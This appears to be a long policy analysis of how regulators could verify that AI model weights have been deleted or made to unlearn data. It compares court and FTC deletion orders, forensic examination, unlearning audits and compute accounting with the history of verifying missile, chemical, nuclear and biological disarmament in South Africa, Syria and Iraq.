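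In the largest settlement so far, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. It also agreed to destroy the downloaded files within 30 days of final judgment and certify this in writing, unless it had a legal duty to keep them. The settlement did not require Anthropic to delete any models. Earlier that year, the judge had ruled that training on books could be lawful fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not.

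Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that unauthorised training is itself infringement, and that deleting the training files or filtering the model's answers afterwards can't undo it. They also argue that the weights may themselves count as a copy of the works, because they are a stable file from which someone may be able to extract the text. If a court agreed, it would have a clearer basis for ordering the weights destroyed. However, their claim about training conflicts with the 2025 fair-use ruling, and European courts have disagreed about whether weights contain copies of the works used in training. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures used to train it. A week later a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they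 had memorised.

Private parties can also agree to destroy software. Perez cites a dispute over data that the analytics company hiQ had collected from LinkedIn. It ended in 2022, when both sides agreed to a judgment requiring hiQ to destroy its source code and the data.

| Case | What had to go | Deadline | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Facebook data and anything derived from it | 10 days after the order took effect | Sworn statement |
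| Everalbum, 2021 | Photos and videos of departing users | 30 days | Sworn statement |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Face data and models | 90 days | Sworn statements |
| Clearview AI (France), 2022 | Data about people in France | 2 months | Proof from the company, which sent none |
| Rite Aid, 2024 | Images and derived models | 45 days | Sworn statement |
| Anthropic book settlement, 2025 | Pirated books, but no models | 30 days after final judgment | Written certification |

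### Looking behind the signature

In the United States, a person who knowingly lies in a sworn statement can go to prison for perjury for up to five years, so an executive is likely to ask questions before signing one. But an executive who honestly repeats what the engineers reported commits no crime if a copy later turns up in a backup.

Violating an FTC order can also lead to civil penalties. In 2025 the maximum was about $53,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing failure can count separately. If officials counted one violation a day, a company that hid a model for a year would owe at most about $19 million, and only if someone found out. That is less than a fifth of the computing cost of the $100 million model in the earlier example. The FTC can seek much more when it finds many violations, and it obtained $5 billion from Facebook in 2019 for breaking an earlier privacy order.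 In the EU, only 1.3% of the investigations that data protection authorities carried out between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine, according to figures cited in *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026).

Some orders require an independent assessor. Rite Aid had to hire one to review its information security programme, but that is a different task from confirming that it had deleted particular models. Facebook's record shows the limits of a general review. Under an earlier FTC order, the accounting firm PwC regularly assessed Facebook's privacy controls and judged them effective for the two years to February 2017, a period in which Facebook was still waiting for Nix's certificate.

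The most thorough checks come from disputes between companies. When an employee takes trade secrets to a competitor, the two sides often agree on a neutral forensic examiner, or a court appoints one. A typical examination goes as follows:

1. The parties agree which computers, phones, drives and online accounts the examiner may search.
2. The examiner makes an exact copy of each device, so that nobody can alter the evidence afterwards.
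3. The examiner searches the copies for the disputed files, using hashes, file names and key phrases, and checks the system's records for external drives and uploads.
4. Lawyers for both sides argue over which files belong to whom, usually without seeing each other's confidential material.
5. The examiner deletes the agreed files from the original devices, checks the result and reports to the parties or the court.

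The examiner keeps the exact copies until the case ends, so someone has to delete them too. With a frontier model, an outside firm would have a working copy of the weights unless the examination took place in the developer's building.

This approach would have caught the mistake at SCL, since a search of the databases in 2016 would probably have turned up "kogan_import". Records of connected drives can also lead an examiner to undeclared devices. But the approach works best when an opposing party knows what is missing and will pay for the search. A regulator acting for the public has no such party to rely on, and the settlements described above did not require an examiner to confirm that a model had been destroyed.

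Sometimes a whistleblower, rather than an opponent, reveals that data wasn't deleted. Wylie had left Cambridge Analytica before Nix signed the certificate, yet his account did more to expose the surviving data than any clause in an agreement. But regulators can't count on a whistleblower coming forward, and a company that has broken no other rule may have few unhappy employees who know where the copies are.

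### Whether deletion is the right remedy

How hard officials should look for a surviving model depends partly on whether the order to destroy it was justified. In *The Deletion Remedy*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) accepts that destroying a model can deter wrongdoing and prevent further harm, but objects to the way the FTC writes its orders. The orders cover any model trained "in whole or in part" on unlawful data, which he calls a "no bad bytes" rule. Suppose a developer trains a model on ten trillion tokens, 100,000 of which come from one pirated book. The model would probably perform just as well without the book, which makes up one part in 100 million of the data, but the developer would still have to destroy the entire model.

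Supporters of deletion orders compare them to disgorgement, in which a wrongdoer gives up the profits of a wrong. Wilf-Townsend replies that disgorgement must be proportionate to the gain, and that the gain must result from the wrong. He finds the FTC's cases so far plausibly reasonable, but worries about private lawsuits, where even a small claim could threaten a company's survival by putting a whole model at risk. He wants courts to consider how culpable the company was, who would suffer from the deletion, and whether a narrower remedy would be enough.

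In *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, Christina Lee, another US legal scholar, distinguishes orders that punish how a company built a model from orders that respond to harm caused by the model's use. She argues that deletion is often unsuitable in both cases, because many companies may supply, adapt and rely on the same system. Destroying it can hurt customers who did nothing wrong, while the company most at fault may face little penalty.

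Perez is more favourable. He thinks deletion orders could be very useful for AI because the danger lies in the weights and their derivatives, which an order against a company's conduct would leave in place. But he thinks these orders are only as strong as the authorities' ability to verify compliance independently, and that an agency that supervises a company for years is better placed to do this than a court that issues a single order.

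These positions conflict in practice. If courts follow Wilf-Townsend and look for narrower remedies, they could turn to machine unlearning, which is meant to remove the influence of particular data while keeping the rest of the model. That would spare the developer and its customers a large loss, but inspectors would then have to check whether the data's influence is gone, which is in some ways harder than checking whether a model has been deleted.

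### Checking that a model has forgotten

An auditor can check whether a company has deleted a photo from a database by searching for it. Searching doesn't work on a model trained on the photo, because training spreads the influence of each example across many weights. The auditor can instead test for signs that the model was trained on the photo, such as unusually confident predictions about it, but this evidence is never conclusive. A model may make confident predictions about a photo it wasn't trained on because it was trained on similar ones, and a model that was trained on the photo may show little sign of it.

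The cleanest way to remove the influence is to retrain the model without the data, which is too expensive for a large model. Companies would therefore use approximate methods that adjust the existing weights. A standard measure of how well such a method works compares two sets of possible models: those it might produce, and those that training without the data might have produced. The method meets the standard if, for any set of models *H*,

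Pr(unlearned model in *H*) ≤ *e*^ε × Pr(retrained model in *H*) + δ

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. Here δ is a very small allowance for failure, and ε measures how much influence may remain. If both are zero, the two kinds of model are statistically identical. A company that ignores the request altogether has, in effect, an infinite ε.

Lin and colleagues use this measure to model the contest between a company and an auditor. The company chooses ε. Thorough unlearning makes its model less accurate, and the loss grows with the square of the share of the training data it has to remove. The auditor chooses how many tests, *m*, to run, at a cost *c* each. If any test fails, the company pays a fine *p* and has to unlearn the data properly. In the simplest version, the chance of catching the company is

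1 − *e*^(−*m*ε)

and an auditor who knows ε gets the most fine revenue after costs by running

*m* = ln(*p*ε/*c*) / ε

tests, or none if ε is below *c*/*p*. The table applies these formulas to one of the paper's settings, in which the fine is 20 times the cost of a test. The number of tests is an average, so it need not be whole.

| Remaining influence (ε) | Chance that one test catches it | Best number of tests | Chance of catching the company |
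|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 6.9 | 50% |
| 0.14 | 13% | 7.4 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 4.6 | 90% |
| 1 | 63% | 3.0 | 95% |

A company that unlearns almost everything is not worth auditing, because the fines would not pay for the tests. A careless company is so easy to catch that a few tests are enough. Companies between these extremes get the most testing.

In the paper's model, thorough unlearning reduces accuracy more as more people ask for deletion, so the company unlearns less thoroughly. When fines are high and there are many requests, the auditor can then run fewer tests and still catch more violations. With a fine of 20, this happens once the requests cover more than 4.5% of the training data. Lin and colleagues point out that China, which has heavy fines and probably many requests, told companies in 2025 to audit their handling of personal data less often. They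 say this is consistent with their model, but regulators could have had many other reasons.

They also ask whether the auditor should announce the number of tests in advance. In the model, announcing never leaves the auditor worse off, because the auditor can commit to a number chosen with the company's response in mind. But the auditor's payoff includes money from fines as well as the quality of the unlearning. If the auditor cares enough about the money, it announces fewer tests than it would have run in secret, and the company unlearns less. The higher payoff is therefore not a good reason for a regulator to publish its testing plans if its goal is to have the data deleted.

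The figures depend on the generous assumptions that the auditor always has the best possible test, that repeated tests make independent errors, and that the auditor knows how much accuracy the company would lose. Tests on the same model may well make the same mistake, and repeating them would then help less. Lin and colleagues calibrated their simulations on a model that recognises handwritten digits. It had 7,850 parameters and was trained on 1,000 images. A trillion-parameter model is more than 100 million times as large.

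Lin and colleagues say that an auditor can verify ordinary deletion, unlike unlearning, with certainty by querying the database. That is true of a database the auditor can search, but not of weights that someone may have copied elsewhere. An unlearning auditor has the model and can become more confident by running more tests, but repeated tests of the declared servers cannot reveal a hidden copy.

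When a regulator orders a company to make a model unlearn data, an auditor can test only the model the company presents. If the company has kept the original weights on another server, the presented model may pass every test while the original retains what it learned from that data.

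## How has the destruction of physical weapons been verified?

Governments that agree to scrap missiles or poison gas rarely settle for the signed statements that the FTC accepts. They send inspectors to count the weapons beforehand, watch the destruction and keep looking afterwards. The details vary, but most agreements follow roughly the same procedure:

1. The owner submits a baseline declaration giving the number, type and location of the weapons.
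2. Inspectors visit the declared sites and compare what they find with the declaration.
3. They identify each item or container, and seal it where necessary, so that the owner cannot use it or swap it for a dummy.
4. They watch the owner destroy the items by an agreed method.
5. They go on inspecting in case the owner left something out.

Inspectors have become good at accounting for the weapons an owner declares. Finding undeclared weapons has depended much more on the owner's cooperation, and sometimes on luck.

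### Missiles and poison gas

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The two countries exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bases, and in July and August 1988 inspectors visited the listed sites to check the counts. Soviet inspectors then watched workers in Arizona cut cruise missiles in half lengthwise, and American inspectors watched Soviet crews blow up SS-20 missiles. By the 1991 deadline the two sides had eliminated 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

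The treaty let each country remove and keep the nuclear warheads and guidance systems before destroying the missiles, so inspectors did not see any warheads destroyed. This was acceptable because a warhead is of limited use without something to carry it. Melting a developer's servers would achieve much less if the developer had already moved the weights to another drive, since any suitable servers can run them.

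The treaty also provided for years of further checks. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. An SS-20 was more than 16 metres long, so inspectors did not need to search small items such as briefcases.

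Inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had no right to search undeclared sites, which the United States and the Soviet Union monitored by satellite. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23s, missiles the treaty banned. The Soviet Union had supplied them without telling the United States, and argued that it didn't have to list them because it had handed them over before signing the treaty. A developer could likewise argue that it didn't have to list copies of a model it had given to partners before a deletion agreement.

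The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers far more countries. Inspectors from its Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checked the declared stocks, sealed storage bunkers and stayed at the destruction plants while they ran. At a typical plant, machines drained the agent from each shell, and a furnace or chemical reactor destroyed the agent. Inspectors could count the shells, read the flow meters and have the waste analysed. The convention forbids dumping the weapons at sea, burying them or burning them in open pits, partly because the result would be hard for inspectors to confirm.

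In July 2023, the United States destroyed its last sarin rockets in Kentucky. By then, eight countries had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent they had declared. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2024) refers to a "post-destruction phase". The British ambassador specified "all declared chemical weapon stockpiles" when she welcomed the result (Roper, in *Statement to the 104th Session of the Executive Council*).

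The convention has a stronger tool for dealing with undeclared weapons than the INF Treaty had. Any member can request a challenge inspection of another at about 12 hours' notice, and the suspect cannot refuse (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). But another government has to make the accusation, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that governments tend not to when a great power protects the suspect. They suggest that an AI treaty should instead trigger inspections automatically when monitoring detects unusual computing activity. Such monitoring would not detect a copy of the weights on an unplugged drive.

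### South Africa's dismantled bombs

South Africa got rid of its nuclear weapons before any inspector knew for certain that they existed. By 1991 it had secretly taken apart six bombs and an unfinished seventh, melted the uranium into ingots and destroyed most of the records. It then joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required it to declare all its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. South Africa declared hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium but didn't say what it had been for.

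The IAEA's members asked it to verify that the list was complete. Its inspectors were beginning to treat completeness as a separate task. PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of conversations among former inspectors, describes how they settled on the phrase "correctness and completeness". A declaration was correct if everything on it existed, and complete if the country had nothing else to declare.

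With uranium, inspectors can test completeness by calculation. An enrichment plant takes in natural uranium, about 0.71% of which is the isotope uranium-235. It turns this into a small amount of product with a higher share of uranium-235 and a large amount of waste with a lower share. The plant cannot create or destroy uranium, so the amounts going in and coming out have to match. If the plant took in a mass *F*, and the shares of uranium-235 in the feed, product and waste were *f*, *p* and *w*, the mass of product was

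*P* = *F* × (*f* − *w*) / (*p* − *w*)

Suppose a plant took in 100 tonnes of natural uranium and made product containing 90% uranium-235. If the waste contained 0.30% uranium-235, the plant made about 458 kg of product. If the waste contained 0.35%, it made only about 403 kg. A country that reported 0.35% when the true figure was 0.30% could therefore hide about 55 kg, roughly the amount in one South African bomb.

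This calculation, called a material balance, is only as accurate as the records and measurements it uses. South Africa had kept 15 years of detailed operating records from its enrichment plants, apparently against its own rules. Inspectors worked through them with hand calculators and sent samples of the paper and ink to forensic laboratories in several countries, which all confirmed the records' dates. They also had to sample thousands of drums of waste to measure the uranium in it.

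In September 1992 the IAEA reported "apparent discrepancies" in the uranium-235 balances at two South African plants, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built and dismantled nuclear weapons. Once inspectors included the uranium from the bombs, they found that the amount of highly enriched uranium the pilot plant could have produced was consistent with the country's declaration.

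Inspectors also had to establish that the bombs were gone. South Africa had kept important parts from each one, along with records of the part numbers, so inspectors could match the parts to individual bombs. Officials let inspectors go anywhere and talk to anyone, but the team could not investigate foreign suppliers or the military systems meant to deliver the bombs (Kelley, 2023, *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*). Kelley, the only weapons engineer involved, needed about 30 days in the field, while reconciling the uranium figures took hundreds of person-days.

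According to South African History Online, the IAEA confirmed in August 1994 that South Africa had dismantled its nuclear bombs. The IAEA did not reach a broader conclusion until 2010, partly because some of the waste was hard to measure. It then included South Africa among the countries where it had found "no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities", and concluded on that basis that all the nuclear material there remained in peaceful use.

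The value of a finding of "no indication" depends on how likely the search was to find something, as with a company's report of "no evidence" of theft. In South Africa, inspectors were quite likely to notice a missing bomb's worth of uranium because they could check the material balance. The same finding would be far less reassuring after a search of a developer's offices for copies of a model, because that search would be much less likely to find one.

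The South African case also included a small version of the problem of verifying that weights have been deleted. The programme's records showed which part went where, and could have helped someone restart it. After checking the records, the inspectors loaded them onto trucks, took them into the desert and burned them. South Africa said that it had allowed no copies, but one of the inspectors admitted in the PNNL conversations that "we don't know". The inspectors could calculate how much uranium the country had made, but had no comparable way to work out how many times someone had copied the records.

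Kelley's first lesson for future inspections is not to destroy evidence before anyone has analysed it thoroughly. A developer might wipe its access logs and training records along with the weights to show that it was serious, but this would destroy the best evidence that it had complied.

South Africa had strong reasons to help, unlike Iraq, where some of the same inspectors were facing a hostile government. South Africa had also run chemical and biological weapons programmes, but only the end of its nuclear programme was verified internationally, according to *Lessons Learned Dismantlement South Africa's Biological, Chemical and Nuclear Weapons*.

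### Syria's incomplete list

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus, killed about 1,400 people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. Ships took the chemicals abroad in 2014 for destruction, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 facilities. This would have been one of the fastest disarmament operations ever, but Syria's declaration was incomplete.

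Syria amended its chemical weapons declaration more than a dozen times as inspectors questioned it. The inspectors found traces of agents that Syria had not listed, and its munitions figures were inconsistent. By May 2026, Syria had resolved only seven of the 26 issues inspectors had raised since 2014, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Syrian forces also used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017, three years after the declared stockpile had left the country. Inspectors could therefore be almost sure that the declaration was incomplete, but they could not find what was missing.

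That changed after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government gave inspectors access to sites, former weapons experts and documents. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW now had information pointing to more than 100 others. In a March report, the OPCW (2026) said it was reassessing the whole programme and making a new inventory of every site, munition and piece of equipment, in effect redoing the baseline twelve years after the original declaration.

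In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets and thousands of pages of documents at several undeclared sites in Syria. The rockets were of the type used in Ghouta, according to UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The bombs matched those used in the 2017 attacks on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, according to Army Times's *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026). Britain called the finds further proof that Assad had tried to deceive the world. Russia, his former ally, objected that the OPCW was assigning blame too quickly.

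Syria added 42 of the bombs to its declaration, and in August the OPCW verified their destruction. The OPCW's director-general said this was the first time since 2014 that it had verified the destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria, according to the Syrian state news agency (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). In early November, inspectors identified more equipment that they believe was for making or using chemical weapons.

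Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons may never be complete. The Syrian army opened an investigation after 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo. Israeli air strikes on suspected chemical weapons sites have also complicated the search. Flatoff (2026) reports in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, doubts that a "100-percent accurate declaration" is possible.

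A change of government or management could also help inspectors find a hidden model, because new leaders have less reason to protect their predecessors' secrets. But inspectors in Syria were looking for objects that nobody could duplicate, so each bomb they destroyed left one fewer. If a developer's new managers handed over a hidden drive, inspectors would still have to ask whether anyone had already copied it.

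### The forgotten smallpox vials

Smallpox virus is more like a weights file, since a laboratory with one live sample can grow as much as it likes. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, laboratories destroyed their samples or sent them to one of two official repositories. These are now at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and a Russian state laboratory in Siberia. WHO teams regularly inspect both repositories, but the WHO relied mainly on countries' own reports about all other laboratories.

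On 1 July 2014, a scientist clearing out a cold storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus in Bethesda found cardboard boxes of glass vials. Six vials were labelled "variola", the scientific name for the smallpox virus, and appeared to date from the 1950s. The boxes had stayed there after the Food and Drug Administration took over the laboratory in 1972. Tests at the CDC found smallpox DNA in all six vials and live virus in at least two. The CDC destroyed the six vials in February 2015 with WHO observers present.

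Nobody appears to have hidden the vials. The United States had good reason to declare its stocks accurately, since it hosts one of the two repositories, but its declaration was wrong for more than thirty years. A search of the campus after the discovery also found forgotten samples of ricin and of the bacterium that causes plague. A developer could likewise honestly believe it has deleted every copy of a model when one remains on a forgotten drive.

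Inspectors could at least read the labels, although labels can be wrong. In 2021 a laboratory worker in Pennsylvania found vials marked "smallpox" that contained vaccinia, the much milder related virus used in the vaccine. An encrypted drive would have no reliable label, and inspectors could not test its contents without the key.

Destroying every vial would not permanently prevent access to the virus either, because scientists have published its genetic sequence. In 2017 Canadian researchers announced that they had rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from mail-order DNA fragments for about $100,000. Similarly, a developer could train a deleted model again.

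### How weights differ from weapons

| | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Smallpox virus | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countable or copyable | Countable | Countable, by shell or by tonne | Copyable in a suitable laboratory | Copyable on an ordinary computer |
| Detectable | By radiation at close range | By chemical traces, sometimes years later | By testing a sample | By reading the drive, unless the file is encrypted |
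| Raw-material balance | Yes, for uranium and plutonium | Partly, from purchases of ingredients | No | No, for copies |
| Cost of a replacement | Years of work, without spare uranium or plutonium | A new production run | Very little with one live sample | Almost nothing with one copy; $100 million in the earlier example without one |
| What a witness can see | Dismantled parts, though perhaps not the design | Emptied shells and tested waste | Sterilised vials | A wiped or melted drive |

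The last row overstates how similar weights are to weapons. A witness who watches a missile explode knows that the other side has one fewer missile. A witness can also confirm that a drive has melted, but not whether the other side still has a working copy of the weights, which matters much more than how many copies it has.

An undeclared drive is also weaker evidence of a violation than an undeclared chemical weapon. Sarin has no civilian use, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, whereas a cluster of AI chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. An undeclared sarin shell is therefore a violation in itself, but every office contains drives, so inspectors who found an undeclared one would have to prove what is on it.

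The material balance is the most important tool that inspectors would lose in moving from physical weapons to model weights. In South Africa, it let them check the country's declaration against something the country could not easily have faked, without finding every hiding place. AI inspectors would need a substitute, and the most obvious candidate is the computing used in training.

### Training compute as a raw material

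Training a frontier model takes months on thousands of specialised chips, and both the chips and the electricity leave records. A verifier could roughly account for how the chips were used by comparing the total declared work with the work they could have done.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI counterparts to 24 of the IAEA's methods. One method requires countries to submit itemised lists of nuclear material, and Krawec suggests a confidential inventory of a data centre's hardware, including chips, memory and storage, as its counterpart. This would provide the starting figure for a compute balance. Krawec rates the inventory's feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand one.

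Suppose a developer declares 25,000 chips, each of which can sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second. Over a year they can perform about 3.2 × 10²⁶. The developer accounts for them like this:

| Use of the chips over one year | Calculations |
|---|---|
| Main training run | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Experiments and smaller models | 0.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Answers to customers | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Repairs and idle time | 0.3 × 10²⁶ |
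| Not accounted for | 0.4 × 10²⁶ |
| **Total capacity** | **3.2 × 10²⁶** |

The unexplained part equals about 46 days of the whole cluster's work, enough to train a second model with 40% of the computing used for the first. Inspectors would want to see logs of that work. They might find an ordinary explanation, such as an unrecorded failed run, or they might find a model the developer had not declared.

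As with uranium, small errors can conceal a lot. If the verifier knows the chips' real speed only to within 5%, the total is uncertain by 1.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, about a sixth of the main training run. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, this margin would be enough a year later to train a model about as capable as the first. Fine-tuning a version with 10²³ calculations would use only 0.03% of the cluster's yearly capacity, which is well within the error. The balance covers only the chips on the inventory, so a developer could also train the extra model in an undeclared data centre.

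Better measurement would reduce these errors, but even a perfect balance could not count copies. If a developer has trained several models, the computing it has used for training is

*C* = *C*₁ + *C*₂ + … + *C*ₙ

with one term for each model. The number of copies of each model doesn't appear anywhere in the sum. A second South African bomb would have needed another 55 kg of uranium, but a second copy of a model needs no further training, so a developer with one copy and a developer with a thousand would have identical training records.

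Copying weights uses storage space, so inspectors could in principle account for storage instead. A proof of secure erasure does this for a single machine. The method fails across a whole country because storage is too cheap and common to track, whereas enriched uranium comes from a few large plants.

Compute records would be most useful for checking the baseline declaration. They could show that a developer had trained four large models but listed only three, and they could later reveal an attempt to train a replacement for a deleted model. Inspectors would have to consult the access logs and the people who had handled the files to find out how many copies of the four models existed.

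## Why could inspectors not confirm that Iraq had destroyed its weapons?

In the summer of 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed much of its stock of banned weapons with no inspectors present. It later said the weapons were gone, which turned out to be essentially true. UN inspectors worked in Iraq until 1998, and again from November 2002, but could not confirm that they were gone. In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded. South Africa had also dismantled its nuclear bombs in secret, but it kept parts and records that inspectors could check, whereas Iraq said it had destroyed most of its records too.

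### Secret destruction and staged admissions

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* required Iraq to accept the destruction of all its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 km. Iraq had 15 days to declare what it owned, and inspectors were to supervise the destruction. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) handled the chemical, biological and missile inspections, and the IAEA handled the nuclear inspections.

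Iraq at first decided to hold back two-thirds of its working missiles. UNSCOM (1998) later calculated that Iraq had presented 48 missiles and 30 missile warheads designed for chemical or biological agents for supervised destruction, and had kept back 85 missiles and 45 such warheads. In early July 1991 Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, ordered his staff to destroy the hidden weapons. UNMOVIC, the inspectorate that replaced UNSCOM, reported in *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) that Iraqi officials said they did this because the weapons would "complicate matters and prolong the process with UNSCOM".

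Iraq admitted what it had done over several years.

| Date | What Iraq admitted |
|---|---|
| March 1992 | It had hidden weapons from the inspectors and destroyed them the previous summer |
| July 1995 | It had produced biological agents, though not weapons |
| August 1995 | It had put those agents into bombs and missile warheads |
| 1996 | It had kept key parts and tools for missile engines until spring 1992 |
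| August 1997 | It had destroyed five missile launchers in October 1991, not in July |

On 20 June 1995, two months before Iraq's August admission, the inspectors had reported that they had a good overall picture of the missile and chemical programmes, and that the remaining uncertainties did not suggest concealment, according to *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*. Seven weeks after that report, Kamal defected to Jordan. Iraq blamed him for the deception and handed over more than a million pages of documents, which it said he had stored on his chicken farm. UNSCOM had to revise its favourable conclusions, and from then on it asked for physical or documentary proof of almost everything.

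After he defected, Kamal told inspectors that he had ordered all the weapons destroyed. He was right, but the inspectors had no way to check.

### What a witness was worth

UNSCOM's fullest accounting is enclosed with *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999). It covers 127,941 filled and empty shells, rockets, bombs and warheads for chemical or biological use that Iraq said it had in January 1991. The number that inspectors could account for depended heavily on how Iraq had disposed of the weapons.

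| What Iraq said had happened | Munitions declared | Munitions accounted for or accepted as destroyed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| They survived the war | 56,281 | Practically all | About 100% |
| Bombing destroyed them in the war | 41,998 | About 34,000 | 81% |
| Iraq destroyed them by itself | 29,662 | About 13,660 | 46% |

The inspectors and the government were the same in all three cases, but enemy bombing had left better evidence than Iraq's own disposal teams, who had melted many of the casings into ingots that could have come from anything. The gap looks less alarming in military terms, because about 15,900 of the munitions in the last row that UNSCOM could not verify were empty, though Iraq said about 100 had contained biological agents.

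### Counting missiles by their engines

Inspectors had the most success with Scud missiles. Iraq had imported 819 from a single supplier, which gave UNSCOM the delivery records and engine serial numbers. Iraq said it had used up 686 in wars, tests and training. UNSCOM had watched 48 more being destroyed, and Iraq had destroyed the remaining 85 in secret. Inspectors dug up the wreckage of those 85 in 1996 and 1997 and identified engines from 83. In November 1997, UNSCOM's members concluded that they had accounted for 817 of the 819 missiles.

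The missile count was less certain than that figure suggested. Much of the accounting for the 686 rested on Iraq's own documents, and UNMOVIC later questioned a claim that Iraq had used up 14 good missiles as targets for an interception project. Inspectors found no trace of seven missiles that Iraq had built itself and described as training models, and they had not recovered the remains of about 50 conventional warheads. Iraq also had no records showing that it had destroyed 544 tonnes of fuel and oxidiser. It said the propellants would have expired anyway, but UNMOVIC judged they would still work.

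Engine parts were harder to account for. When a first dig turned up far fewer than Iraq had listed, Iraq said it had dug up most of the others in 1992 and melted them. Inspectors then tried to account for the parts by weight. When the ingots also fell short, Iraq said it had thrown the missing parts, two tonnes in all, into rivers. Inspectors recovered 300 to 400 kg of them. Iraq said it had melted nearly all of its 35 imported turbo-pumps, which feed fuel to the engine, but the ingots contained evidence of only three. Iraq also claimed to have used some of the pumps in tests six months before they arrived in the country.

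All these explanations could have been true, and people who destroy things in a hurry do lose track of what they destroyed. But Iraq offered each new explanation only after the previous one had failed a check.

### Digging up the bombs at Al Aziziyah

The R-400 was an aerial bomb that Iraq built in 1990 for chemical agents and then adapted for biological ones. Iraq said it had filled 157 of the bombs with biological agents and destroyed them all at the Al Aziziyah firing range in July 1991. In 1997 UNSCOM dug there and found three whole bombs and fragments of about 20 more, but stopped because of unexploded munitions. Iraq resumed the dig in February 2003, hoping to satisfy UNMOVIC. By 3 March it had recovered eight whole bombs, 94 base plates and more than 250 other fragments. If every base plate came from a different bomb, the two digs accounted for about 125 of the 157.

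UNMOVIC still doubted that digging could show whether Iraq had destroyed all its biological R-400 bombs. Their base plates looked exactly like those of chemical R-400s, although a black stripe or an epoxy coating on some fragments suggested a biological bomb. Inspectors also could not be sure that 157 was the right number of biological bombs to look for, because Iraq had raised its figure for all R-400s from 1,200 to 1,550 after admitting to the biological programme. A photograph also showed biological R-400s at a different airbase in October 1991, three months after Iraq said it had destroyed them.

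UNSCOM was unsure how many R-400 bombs Iraq had built, but it saw that a count of parachute tails would set an upper limit. Each bomb needed a tail, and Iraq took the tails from a stock of imported bombs. Iraq supplied figures for the tails in 1998, but UNSCOM left the country before it could check them in the field.

### Sampling the VX dump

Iraq admitted making 3.9 tonnes of the nerve agent VX and said it had poured the last 1.5 tonnes onto the ground in 1991. That was less than 0.4% of the 412.5 tonnes of chemical agent Iraq had in bulk storage at the start of that year. Inspectors watched the other 411 tonnes being destroyed.

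UNSCOM's samples from the dump site contained a chemical that VX breaks down into, so Iraq had probably dumped some VX there, but soil samples could not show how much. The samples also contained a stabiliser for VX, spread so widely and deeply that UNMOVIC thought Iraq must have used far more of it than the few grams it had declared. The stabiliser mattered because VX spoils within weeks without it but might last for years with it. Experts whom UNSCOM consulted in 1998 thought that Iraq could have made 50 to 100 tonnes of VX before the war.

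Iraq also said it had never put VX into missile warheads. In 1998 one laboratory found traces of VX breakdown products on pieces of destroyed warheads. In a second set of tests, one laboratory found a chemical that could have come from a nerve agent or, according to some experts, from a detergent. Two others found no nerve agent traces.

In February 2003 Iraq proposed a way to measure how much VX it had dumped. UNMOVIC doubted that the method would be accurate enough. It added that confirming the 1.5 tonnes would not show whether Iraq had learned to make VX stable enough to store, which was the main question.

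### Working back from the growth medium

Iraq had imported far more growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which bacteria are grown, than its small civilian biotechnology industry could use. UNSCOM used the import figures to expose a biological weapons programme that Iraq had denied for four years. When UNSCOM confronted Iraq with the figures in 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents.

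It was much less useful for working out how much anthrax Iraq had made. Iraq declared 8,445 litres. UNSCOM estimated that Iraq could have made between 15,000 and 25,000 litres from the growth medium it could not account for. The capacity of Iraq's fermenters suggested 22,000 to 39,000 litres. Both estimates were of what Iraq could have produced, and actual output could have been lower because a factory can run below capacity or spoil a batch.

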